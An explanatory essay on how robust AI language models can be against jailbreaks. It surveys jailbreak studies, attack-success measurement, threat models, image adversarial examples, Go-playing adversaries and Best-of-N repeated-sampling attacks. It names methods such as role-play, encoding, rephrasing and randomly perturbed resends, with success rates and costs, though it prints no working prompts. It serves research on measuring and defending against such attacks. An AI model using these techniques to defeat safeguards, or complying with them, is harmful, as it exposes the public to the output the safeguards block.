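# What the growing list of simple jailbreaks implies about how robust AI models can be

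## What are cheap attacks, and what would a robust model be?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI language model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. People began trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT as soon as it was released in late 2022, and most of the early ones took no technical skill. Users asked the model to play a character without rules, put the request into a code or a rare language, reworded it, or just sent it again. Developers have since patched many of these jailbreaks, but new ones still appear. It is unclear what this implies about how robust a language model can be.

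In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 user accounts had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over one year. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, the success rate of roughly 71% of the prompts fell below 10%. Rewording a small share of the text in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

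Separate filters also become less effective over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Simple jailbreaks have kept appearing in 2026. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a simple jailbreak of ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok, the model of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In August, Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported a new variant of the old encoding attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the safety research group FAR.AI, gives one reason why patching one attack does so little to stop the next. Companies block the exact wording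 of a prompt once it circulates widely, but the mechanism behind it can still work in a newly worded prompt.

A cheap attack takes little skill, time or money. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) compares jailbreaks to the older *adversarial examples*, which are inputs (usually images) that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. It notes that a language model can be attacked in ordinary language, so far more people can carry out an attack. Research at the Wharton School, covered in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, suggests that many of the persuasion tactics that influence people may also influence AI models.

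### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. At that stage it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a recipe. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this in two stages.

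In the first stage, a reasoning model answers safety-related requests with OpenAI's written policy in its prompt, and a second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the chat model on the remaining answers without the policy in the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Under the older refusal training, the grade depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the grade to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is adherence to the policy, each between 0 and 1. An answer that severely violates the policy has *s* = 0, so its grade is 0 however helpful it is.

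Both stages adjust the model's weights until it tends to behave well on the examples, rather than installing a rule. The developer hopes this tendency carries over to requests nobody thought to include, but it does so imperfectly. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics, then refused to give exactly the same information when the question was worded more suspiciously.

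Simply training a model to refuse more also makes it turn down harmless requests, a problem called *over-refusal*. So developers of hosted models usually use a *layered defence*, which combines safety training with input and output filters and monitoring. The meaning of a test result depends on which layers were tested. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, are for the model alone, without the classifiers used in the actual product.

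### How researchers count a success

A jailbreak test needs a set of harmful requests, a method for turning each request into an attack, and a judge, who may be a person but is often another model. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because researchers count goals reached rather than attacks launched. Against the same model, an attacker who gets many tries at each request and needs only one to succeed will show a higher ASR than an attacker who gets a single try.

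An ASR means little without the number of attempts. One published comparison gave a new method an ASR of 89% and an older one 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the older method had one. If each try works with probability *p*, then *K* independent tries produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that is 98%. Best-of-N attacks rely on this effect by trying many randomly altered versions of one request and counting any success.

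The requests can be at fault as well. When the same researchers went through ten "harmful" political requests in a well-known evaluation, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly fine in two. And the judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is *α*, the rate a study can expect to measure is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

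where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system measures 60% and the other 46%, because the judge errs in different directions.

Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted a success only when all three agreed. On 600 responses that people had labelled, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held for every attack, one that truly worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%. Their threshold for a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works across most harmful requests in a domain, is also 75%, so their headline count is probably too low.

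Other groups use different definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it as an attack that must reliably extract forbidden information roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. Piet and colleagues define it as a piece of text that works when placed before any harmful request.

### What a threat model fixes

Every such number also depends on a *threat model*, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. *SoK* (2026), a survey, sorts jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism, and their requirements vary widely. Some need access to a model's internal signals, some need a second language model to write and refine the prompts, and some need only an extended conversation.

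The most important choice is whether the attacker may react. A *static* attack stays the same whatever the target answers. An *adaptive* attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They left out adaptive attacks, which they call dynamic, because these cost much more to run, though they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Piet and colleagues assumed an attacker who writes one message by hand and does not know that a detector exists. OpenAI reports static tests and a harsher test in which an attacker adjusts over several turns, gets *n* attempts, and wins if any of them works. The same model could therefore do very well under one of these threat models and poorly under another.

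Threat models also differ in the techniques they allow. A single technique, such as a role play or an encoding, is a *primitive*, and two or more together make a *composite* attack. Timm and colleagues worked with 67 primitives. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 28 attacks, ranging from single primitives to elaborate composites. Most came from *red-teamers*, people authorised to break a system to find its weaknesses.

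### Three things "robust" can mean

In the strictest sense, a model is robust only if no input ever defeats it. A single working jailbreak shows that the model isn't robust, however much effort or computing power it took to find.

In a weaker, statistical sense, a model is robust if any given attack attempt is very unlikely to succeed. Most published figures measure this kind of robustness, including *robust accuracy*, the usual measure for image classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack the threat model allows.

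In the economic sense, a model is robust if finding a working attack costs more than the attack is worth to the attacker. This cost is called the *cost to jailbreak*, the expected money or expert time needed to find a working universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues put it at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, for an attacker who already has their tools.

A model can be robust in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets through, attempts are independent, and each costs the attacker $2 in fees and labour. The attacker should expect to spend $200,000 to get one through. If a working attack is worth $50,000 to them, it isn't worth trying. This model fails the strict test, because working inputs exist, but passes the economic one. If a script can make the attempts for a tenth of a cent each, the expected cost falls to $100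 and the same model fails the economic test too. A model can also pass the economic test despite a high attack success rate. If one attempt in twenty works, but each takes a specialist a week at $5,000, the expected cost is $100,000, still more than the attack is worth.

The value of an attack can also change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer that patches every 24 hours, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak may get only a few answers before it stops working. Competition between models also lowers an attack's value. Attackers can shop around, as Timm and colleagues observe, and nobody has reason to pay $200,000 to break one model if another that is just as useful for the purpose costs $58. This protects the more expensive model but doesn't make the public safer, because attackers can use the other one.

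### Three readings of the record

One explanation for the continuing jailbreaks is that developers' safety training has so far been shallow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) calls safety built around refusal "shallow and brittle", and Yuan and colleagues complain that refusal training stresses when to refuse more than what makes an output unsafe. On this view, the model has learned what harmful requests usually look like. New attacks should then resemble one another, since each puts a request in a form the training did not cover. Better training should help a great deal, even against attacks that nobody trained on, a property that *ASGuard* (2025) calls cross-attack generalisation. Attacks should stay easy while the training stays shallow, then suddenly become much harder when someone finds a deeper method, and remain so.

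Another explanation is that a basic limit guarantees attacks. The argument is that, under some assumptions about the model, an input that produces the forbidden output must exist. If this is right, new attacks will never run out, whoever builds the model. Better training can make the working inputs rarer or stranger but cannot remove them all, at least not without giving up something else, such as the model's usefulness. But an attack can exist and still take a very long time to find, so the argument doesn't predict how much effort an attacker needs. A limit on that effort would follow only from the stronger claim that working attacks must also be easy to find.

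Or robustness may simply depend on how much effort defenders put in. The UK AI Security Institute interprets its own tests this way, saying the strength of safeguards appeared to be "determined mostly by the effort and resource invested". If so, new attacks should cluster at the companies and in the subject areas where defenders have done the least work. Better training should help in proportion to the work put into it, mostly in the areas that work covered, and as one of several defenses, alongside filters, monitoring and fast patching. Attacks should become harder over time against developers who keep investing and stay about as hard against the rest. They could even become easier against a developer who stops investing while attackers' tools improve.

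The limit explanation and the effort explanation can both be true, because the first is about whether attacks exist and the second is about how hard they are to find. Shallow training may result from too little effort.

Shallow training, a basic limit on robustness, or low spending on defence by some companies could each produce a growing list of jailbreaks. Even the most sweeping entry, the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, fits all three readings. The list includes only successful attacks, and it omits the hours each one took and, often, how well defended the target was. Choosing between the readings requires evidence on whether defences stop attacks they were not built for, what the impossibility proofs assume, and how the resources needed for an attack change when the threat model stays the same.

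## What did ten years of adversarial images show?

Image classifiers had a similar problem years before chatbots did, and the research on it shows how much a decade of work can achieve. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a neural network give a chosen wrong answer. They found such a change, usually one that was hard to see, for every picture they tried on every network they studied. In one batch, the network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich.

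Random changes did much less harm than adversarial ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those had only about a sixteenth as much distortion. Some adversarial images also fooled networks they weren't designed for. Digits that fooled one network made a smaller one err 20.3% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as strong caused it no errors. So the weaknesses couldn't all have come from chance features of a single training run.

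### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each of an image's *n* values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most *ε* does best to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the total moves by

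*ε* × *m* × *n*.

A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose *m* is 0.01 and *ε* is 0.007, which in the paper's main example was about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. The total then moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the total would typically move by only 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03. Choosing the directions well therefore moves the total 388 times as far with changes of the same size, and this advantage grows with the size of the image.

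A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that it was close enough for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* sets the change to

*η* = *ε* × sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)),

where *J* is the error that a network with weights *θ* makes on image *x* with correct label *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives, for each pixel, the direction that increases the error. The attacker needs to calculate it only once per image, whereas the earlier method involved a slow search. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with changes of up to a quarter of the full brightness range.

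The attack has held up better than the linear explanation for it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called that explanation "currently generally accepted". But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are much less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. Several later theorems still support the intuition that many dimensions help the attacker, though these results depend heavily on their assumptions.

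### Training on the attacks

The obvious remedy is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. This is *adversarial training*. When Goodfellow and colleagues did it with their one-step attack, the error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise goal:

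min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and *L* is the error. The attacker picks the change *δ* in *S* that makes the error largest. The defender picks the weights *θ* that minimize the average of this worst-case error over the images (the E in the formula).

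Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by changing the image in many small steps. Each step increases the error, then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. For each of several images, they ran this search from 100,000 random starting points, and the runs ended with almost the same error. This suggested that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find a much higher error.

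The quality of the training attack mattered a lot. Networks trained only on large one-step changes learned to handle those but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Network size mattered too, because small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving the same answer to every image. The best networks reached a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

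### Defence and break

Many other researchers tried different methods, and most failed as soon as someone attacked them seriously. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten ways of detecting adversarial images and defeated all ten. Five added no protection against an attack designed for them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade it, they succeeded every time, with changes to the images only 10% larger.

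In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding random steps or steps with no slope. The adversarial images still existed, but the usual gradient-based search could no longer find them. The researchers replaced the steps with no slope with smooth approximations or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute Mądry and colleagues' claims.

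By 2020, almost every new defence came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got past them all. Most added no robustness. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single attack worked on every defence. Many of the defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

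Together, the three studies tested 32 defences and defeated 30, one of them only partly. The cycle has continued since. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a newer defence also owed much of its apparent strength to unhelpful gradients, a problem that two existing tests would have revealed.

This terrible record is weaker evidence for a basic limit on robustness than it looks. Many of the 30 defences made adversarial images harder to find with the particular attack their inventors used, but no rarer. Their failure mainly shows how easy it is to overestimate a defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Adversarial training, the method that survived, is a better guide to how much robustness is achievable.

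### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks depend on details nobody can see because those details help them classify ordinary pictures. An image contains *robust features*, such as the shape of an ear, which survive small changes. It also contains *non-robust features*, faint patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

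To test this, the researchers altered each training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A photo of a dog with a few invisible changes might be labelled "cat", so the collection looks mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on unaltered ones. Only the faint patterns in the altered images matched the labels, so those patterns must carry information about real cats. In another experiment, the researchers built training images that contained only robust features, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network.

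This complicates the idea that jailbreaks come from shallow training and that more of the same training would fix them. These networks had learned their task thoroughly, using every pattern that helped. Ordinary training doesn't favor the patterns a person would use, so more of it wouldn't solve the problem. The goal of the training has to change, as it does in adversarial training. A language model might similarly learn to refuse when it meets wording that usually comes with harmful requests, which may be what happened when OpenAI's o3 refused the more suspicious version of a pyrotechnics question. Such wording helps identify harmful requests in ordinary use, but it is unreliable when an attacker chooses the words.

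Giving up useful features lowers a model's accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

Researchers still disagree about how much the fragile features explain adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are useful in general, since they lose much of their value when a network learns in other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use these features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial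 images to the way networks store information. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can shift one by changing many unrelated ones.

The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes an artificial dataset in which the researchers chose beforehand which features would be fragile. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features, which left fewer to overlap.

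### Where robust accuracy stands now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of images they classify correctly under a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model scored 73.71% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. The best listed result rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and the current record in 2024.

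The leaderboard leaves out some results, such as the 74.97% that Wu, Song and colleagues reported in 2025 for a different kind of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Such figures can fall when someone designs a stronger attack, which lowered one model on the list from 75.28% to 73.10% and another from 71.28% to 64.20%. Adversarial training has held up well, however. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% in 2017, and their entry on the leaderboard is the one at 44.04%.

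Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the current leader and estimated how far the same approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve of the form

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains. Even with unlimited training images of perfect quality, the curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

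Reaching human performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion, and it assumes that nobody finds a more efficient method. Even so, it covers only pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers have made real progress on robustness here, but each further percentage point takes far more effort than the last.

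### The comparison with people

People hardly notice most adversarial changes, which is the usual reason for thinking that models could be much more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the gap between humans and machines as "astonishingly large" and as a sign that the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways. If a brain can resist these changes, presumably no law of nature prevents a machine from doing so.

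To measure the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 adversarial images that the best model had misclassified. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original object was no longer clearly there. For 39% of these invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model.

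So the predicted ceiling of 90% seems to result largely from a fault in the test, because some of the images no longer show the object the network is supposed to identify. Leaving out these invalid images raises human accuracy to 96.46% and the model's to 79.49%, but the gap stays at about 17 points.

The comparison is also unfair to the network because it faced an adaptive attack, which used its weights to find its weaknesses. People then looked at the resulting images, which weren't adapted to them. Bartoldson and colleagues caution that their figures don't show how people would do if someone attacked them directly.

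Some evidence suggests that people would do worse. Bartoldson and colleagues recount that Elsayed and colleagues (2018) misled people with images designed to fool ordinary networks, but only when the people had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used images designed to fool robust networks, and some of these misled people even when they had more time.

Human vision therefore shows that networks could be much more robust against attacks that nobody has tuned to them. But no one has been able to attack a brain with full knowledge of its connections and unlimited attempts, so human vision can't show that any system would withstand such an attack. Networks are easier to attack this way because an attacker can copy one and try a million images on it overnight.

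### A superhuman player that loses

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that regularly beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, without being good at Go itself. It lured KataGo into blunders that a competent amateur would avoid. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in image classification, since the best Go programs play far better than any person. Image classifiers also seem to give up ordinary skill to resist attacks, but a Go program shouldn't have to, because the game is already a contest against an opponent.

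*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports three attempts to fix this. The researchers trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, trained it over several rounds against newly trained adversaries, and replaced its network with a different type. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new adversary trained against them. In one case, the adversary needed only a slight variant of its old strategy and 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

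A basic limit can't explain this result. Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so one side has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, and KataGo hasn't learned it. The training fixed particular positions without teaching KataGo the general idea behind the attack, so it looks a lot like shallow training. The result also counts against the hope that models will become robust just by becoming more capable, since KataGo was already superhuman.

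### What carries over to language models

The lesson about testing is the one that applies most directly to language models. A defence that stops earlier attacks may do nothing against an attacker who has studied it, as researchers showed again in 2025 with twelve language model defences. *Position* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and that the problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

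In the image problem, every change the attacker may make lies in a known set *S*, so the defender can search that set during training. Someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole request, translate it or spread it over a long conversation, and no one can write down the set of all such changes. Adversarial training protects poorly against changes it didn't cover. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply when the attacker could alter pixels slightly more than in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews these defences, concludes that adversarial training doesn't transfer from one threat model to another. A figure such as 74% on CIFAR-10 therefore isn't an estimate of how well a language model could resist free text.

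Success also means something different when the target is a language model. A slightly altered picture of a horse nearly always still shows a horse, so any other label counts as a successful attack. With a language model, someone has to judge whether the request is harmful, and rewording can turn it into one that the model ought to answer. Jailbreaking is harder than fooling an image classifier in one respect, because the answer has to be harmful and also correct and detailed enough to use.

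A language model can also decline to answer, which an ordinary image classifier can't. Carlini and Wagner tested the closest equivalent in vision, detectors that reject suspected attacks. On CIFAR-10, one type of detector could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of harmless images. It would be intolerable for a chatbot to refuse harmless requests at that rate.

Finally, most of the image studies gave the attacker the network's weights, and therefore its gradients. Companies that publish their models' weights give attackers the same advantage, but a user of a hosted model sees only its answers. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the weights helps somewhat. Their CIFAR-10 network got 50.0% of images right when the attacker used the network's gradients, and 64.2% when the same attack used the gradients of a separately trained copy. The developer of a hosted model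 can also watch for repeated attempts, suspend accounts and patch the model. The image benchmarks include none of these defenses, so the network never changes and the attacker can try as many alterations as their computing power allows.

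## Why does trying one request many times work?

The strongest attacks on image classifiers use the network's gradients to search for inputs that fool it. Someone attacking a chatbot can instead send the same request many times. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may answer a request they refused on the previous attempt, and small changes to the wording vary the result further. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often this method alone succeeds.

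### The Best-of-N study

The researchers' program altered a harmful request at random, sent it to a model and had GPT-4o grade the answer. It repeated this until GPT-4o graded an answer as harmful or the program ran out of attempts. For text, the changes resembled very careless typing, with odd capitals and jumbled or wrong letters, but the request stayed readable. The program needed no access to the model's inner workings and didn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

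The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. They checked every flagged answer by hand and counted it as a successful jailbreak if it gave the user relevant information, even if incomplete. Some other groups use a stricter standard.

When the researchers asked once, in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Repeated attempts changed that completely:

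| Model | ASR after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Running the attack on GPT-4o cost about $9 with 100 attempts per request and $866 with 10,000. On the cheapest models, grading the answers accounted for 95% of the cost.

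These models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current models. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) added reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference. In an online discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers put the ASR for the smaller o1-mini at 69.2% after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini.

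Hughes and colleagues also attacked two defended models. One was trained with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a similar model without the defence. The other was Cygnet, a commercial system with further defences. The standard attack worked on only 5% of requests, but a version adapted to Cygnet worked on 67%. As with the image defences, the standard attack's success rate was a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do.

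The method also works on models that accept images or audio. For image attacks, the researchers put the request in an image and varied the look of the text and background. For audio attacks, they varied the sound of a spoken request. With up to 7,200 attempts, the image attack succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 25% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The audio attack succeeded on 59% to 87% of requests, depending on the model.

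### Luck rather than a weak spot

The evidence mostly suggests that repeated attempts work because each one has a small chance of succeeding, so more attempts make a success more likely. There is less support for the other explanation, that the random changes eventually hit on a wording that reliably defeats the model.

When Hughes and colleagues resent a text prompt that had already worked, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They found no link between the kind of change made to a prompt and the subject of the request. The models couldn't distinguish the successful prompts from the failed ones.

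The changes still matter because they make the attempts more varied. With 500 attempts at each request, altering the text produced an attack success rate (ASR) 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending the same words, depending on the model. Setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero lowered the ASR for text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. So most of the useful randomness came from the prompts, and the rest from the model's choice of words.

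Unlike a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse on other requests, a prompt found through Best-of-N works for one request and may fail if sent again. An attacker using Best-of-N also has to recognise the good answer among thousands of refusals and useless replies.

### One request

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially as *N* grows. For *p* = 0.01, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 0.004% after 1,000. At that rate, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 299 attempts.

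The averages in the table fall more slowly than that. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack still failed on 59% of requests after 100 attempts, 37% after 1,000 and 22% after 10,000. If every request had the same *p*, an attack that failed on 59% of them after 100 attempts would fail on only about 0.5% after 1,000.

Hughes and colleagues found that a *power law* describes the averages well:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

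where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) works out at 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves it. When the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the failure rate, so the failure rate eventually follows a power law too.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the difference by reanalyzing the Best-of-N data one request at a time. Failures for each request did fall exponentially, as the formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the average, because some requests are far harder than others.

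A small example shows how this happens. Suppose half the requests have *p* = 0.01 and the other half *p* = 0.0001.

| Attempts | Success where *p* = 0.01 | Success where *p* = 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 82% |

The first few hundred attempts break most of the easy requests. After that, mostly hard ones are left, so progress slows. The average success rate therefore rises only from 32% to 82% while the number of attempts grows a hundredfold, even though the rate for each half of the requests follows a steep exponential. With many levels of difficulty instead of two, the average rises more smoothly.

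To get an exact power law, *p* has to vary in a particular way. A common choice is the *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

*p*^(*α*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β*−1) / B(*α*, *β*),

where *α* and *β* set the shape, and B(*α*, *β*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average failure rate after *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*N* averaged over this density. Multiplying by (1 − *p*)^*N* only raises the exponent of (1 − *p*) from *β* − 1 to *β* + *N* − 1, so the integral has the same form as before and equals

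B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*) = [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × [Γ(*β* + *N*) / Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first bracket doesn't depend on *N*. For large *N* the second is close to *N*^(−*α*), so the average failure rate falls as *N*^(−*α*).

In the simplest case, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so *α* = *β* = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(*N* + 1).

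Intuitively, the requests that remain unbroken after *N* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with *p* that low is roughly proportional to (1/*N*)^*α*. Making ten times as many attempts therefore halves the number of unbroken requests if *α* is 0.3, and cuts it by nine-tenths if *α* is 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of *p* near zero behaves like *p*^(*b*−1). Easy requests don't affect the exponent. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with failures falling faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average's decline.

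The same mathematics applies when language models try a set of maths problems many times. The power law would appear with repeated attempts at any set of tasks that vary widely in difficulty, so it is not evidence of a flaw specific to safety training.

### Forecasting from a small sample

If the curve is regular, a developer can use relatively few attempts to estimate what a much more persistent attacker would achieve. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. For images and audio, where the predictions went up to 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points.

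The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break. One reason is that the researchers' resampling method gave *p* = 0 to any request that hadn't yet produced a harmful answer. Many such requests have a small chance of success and would work with more attempts.

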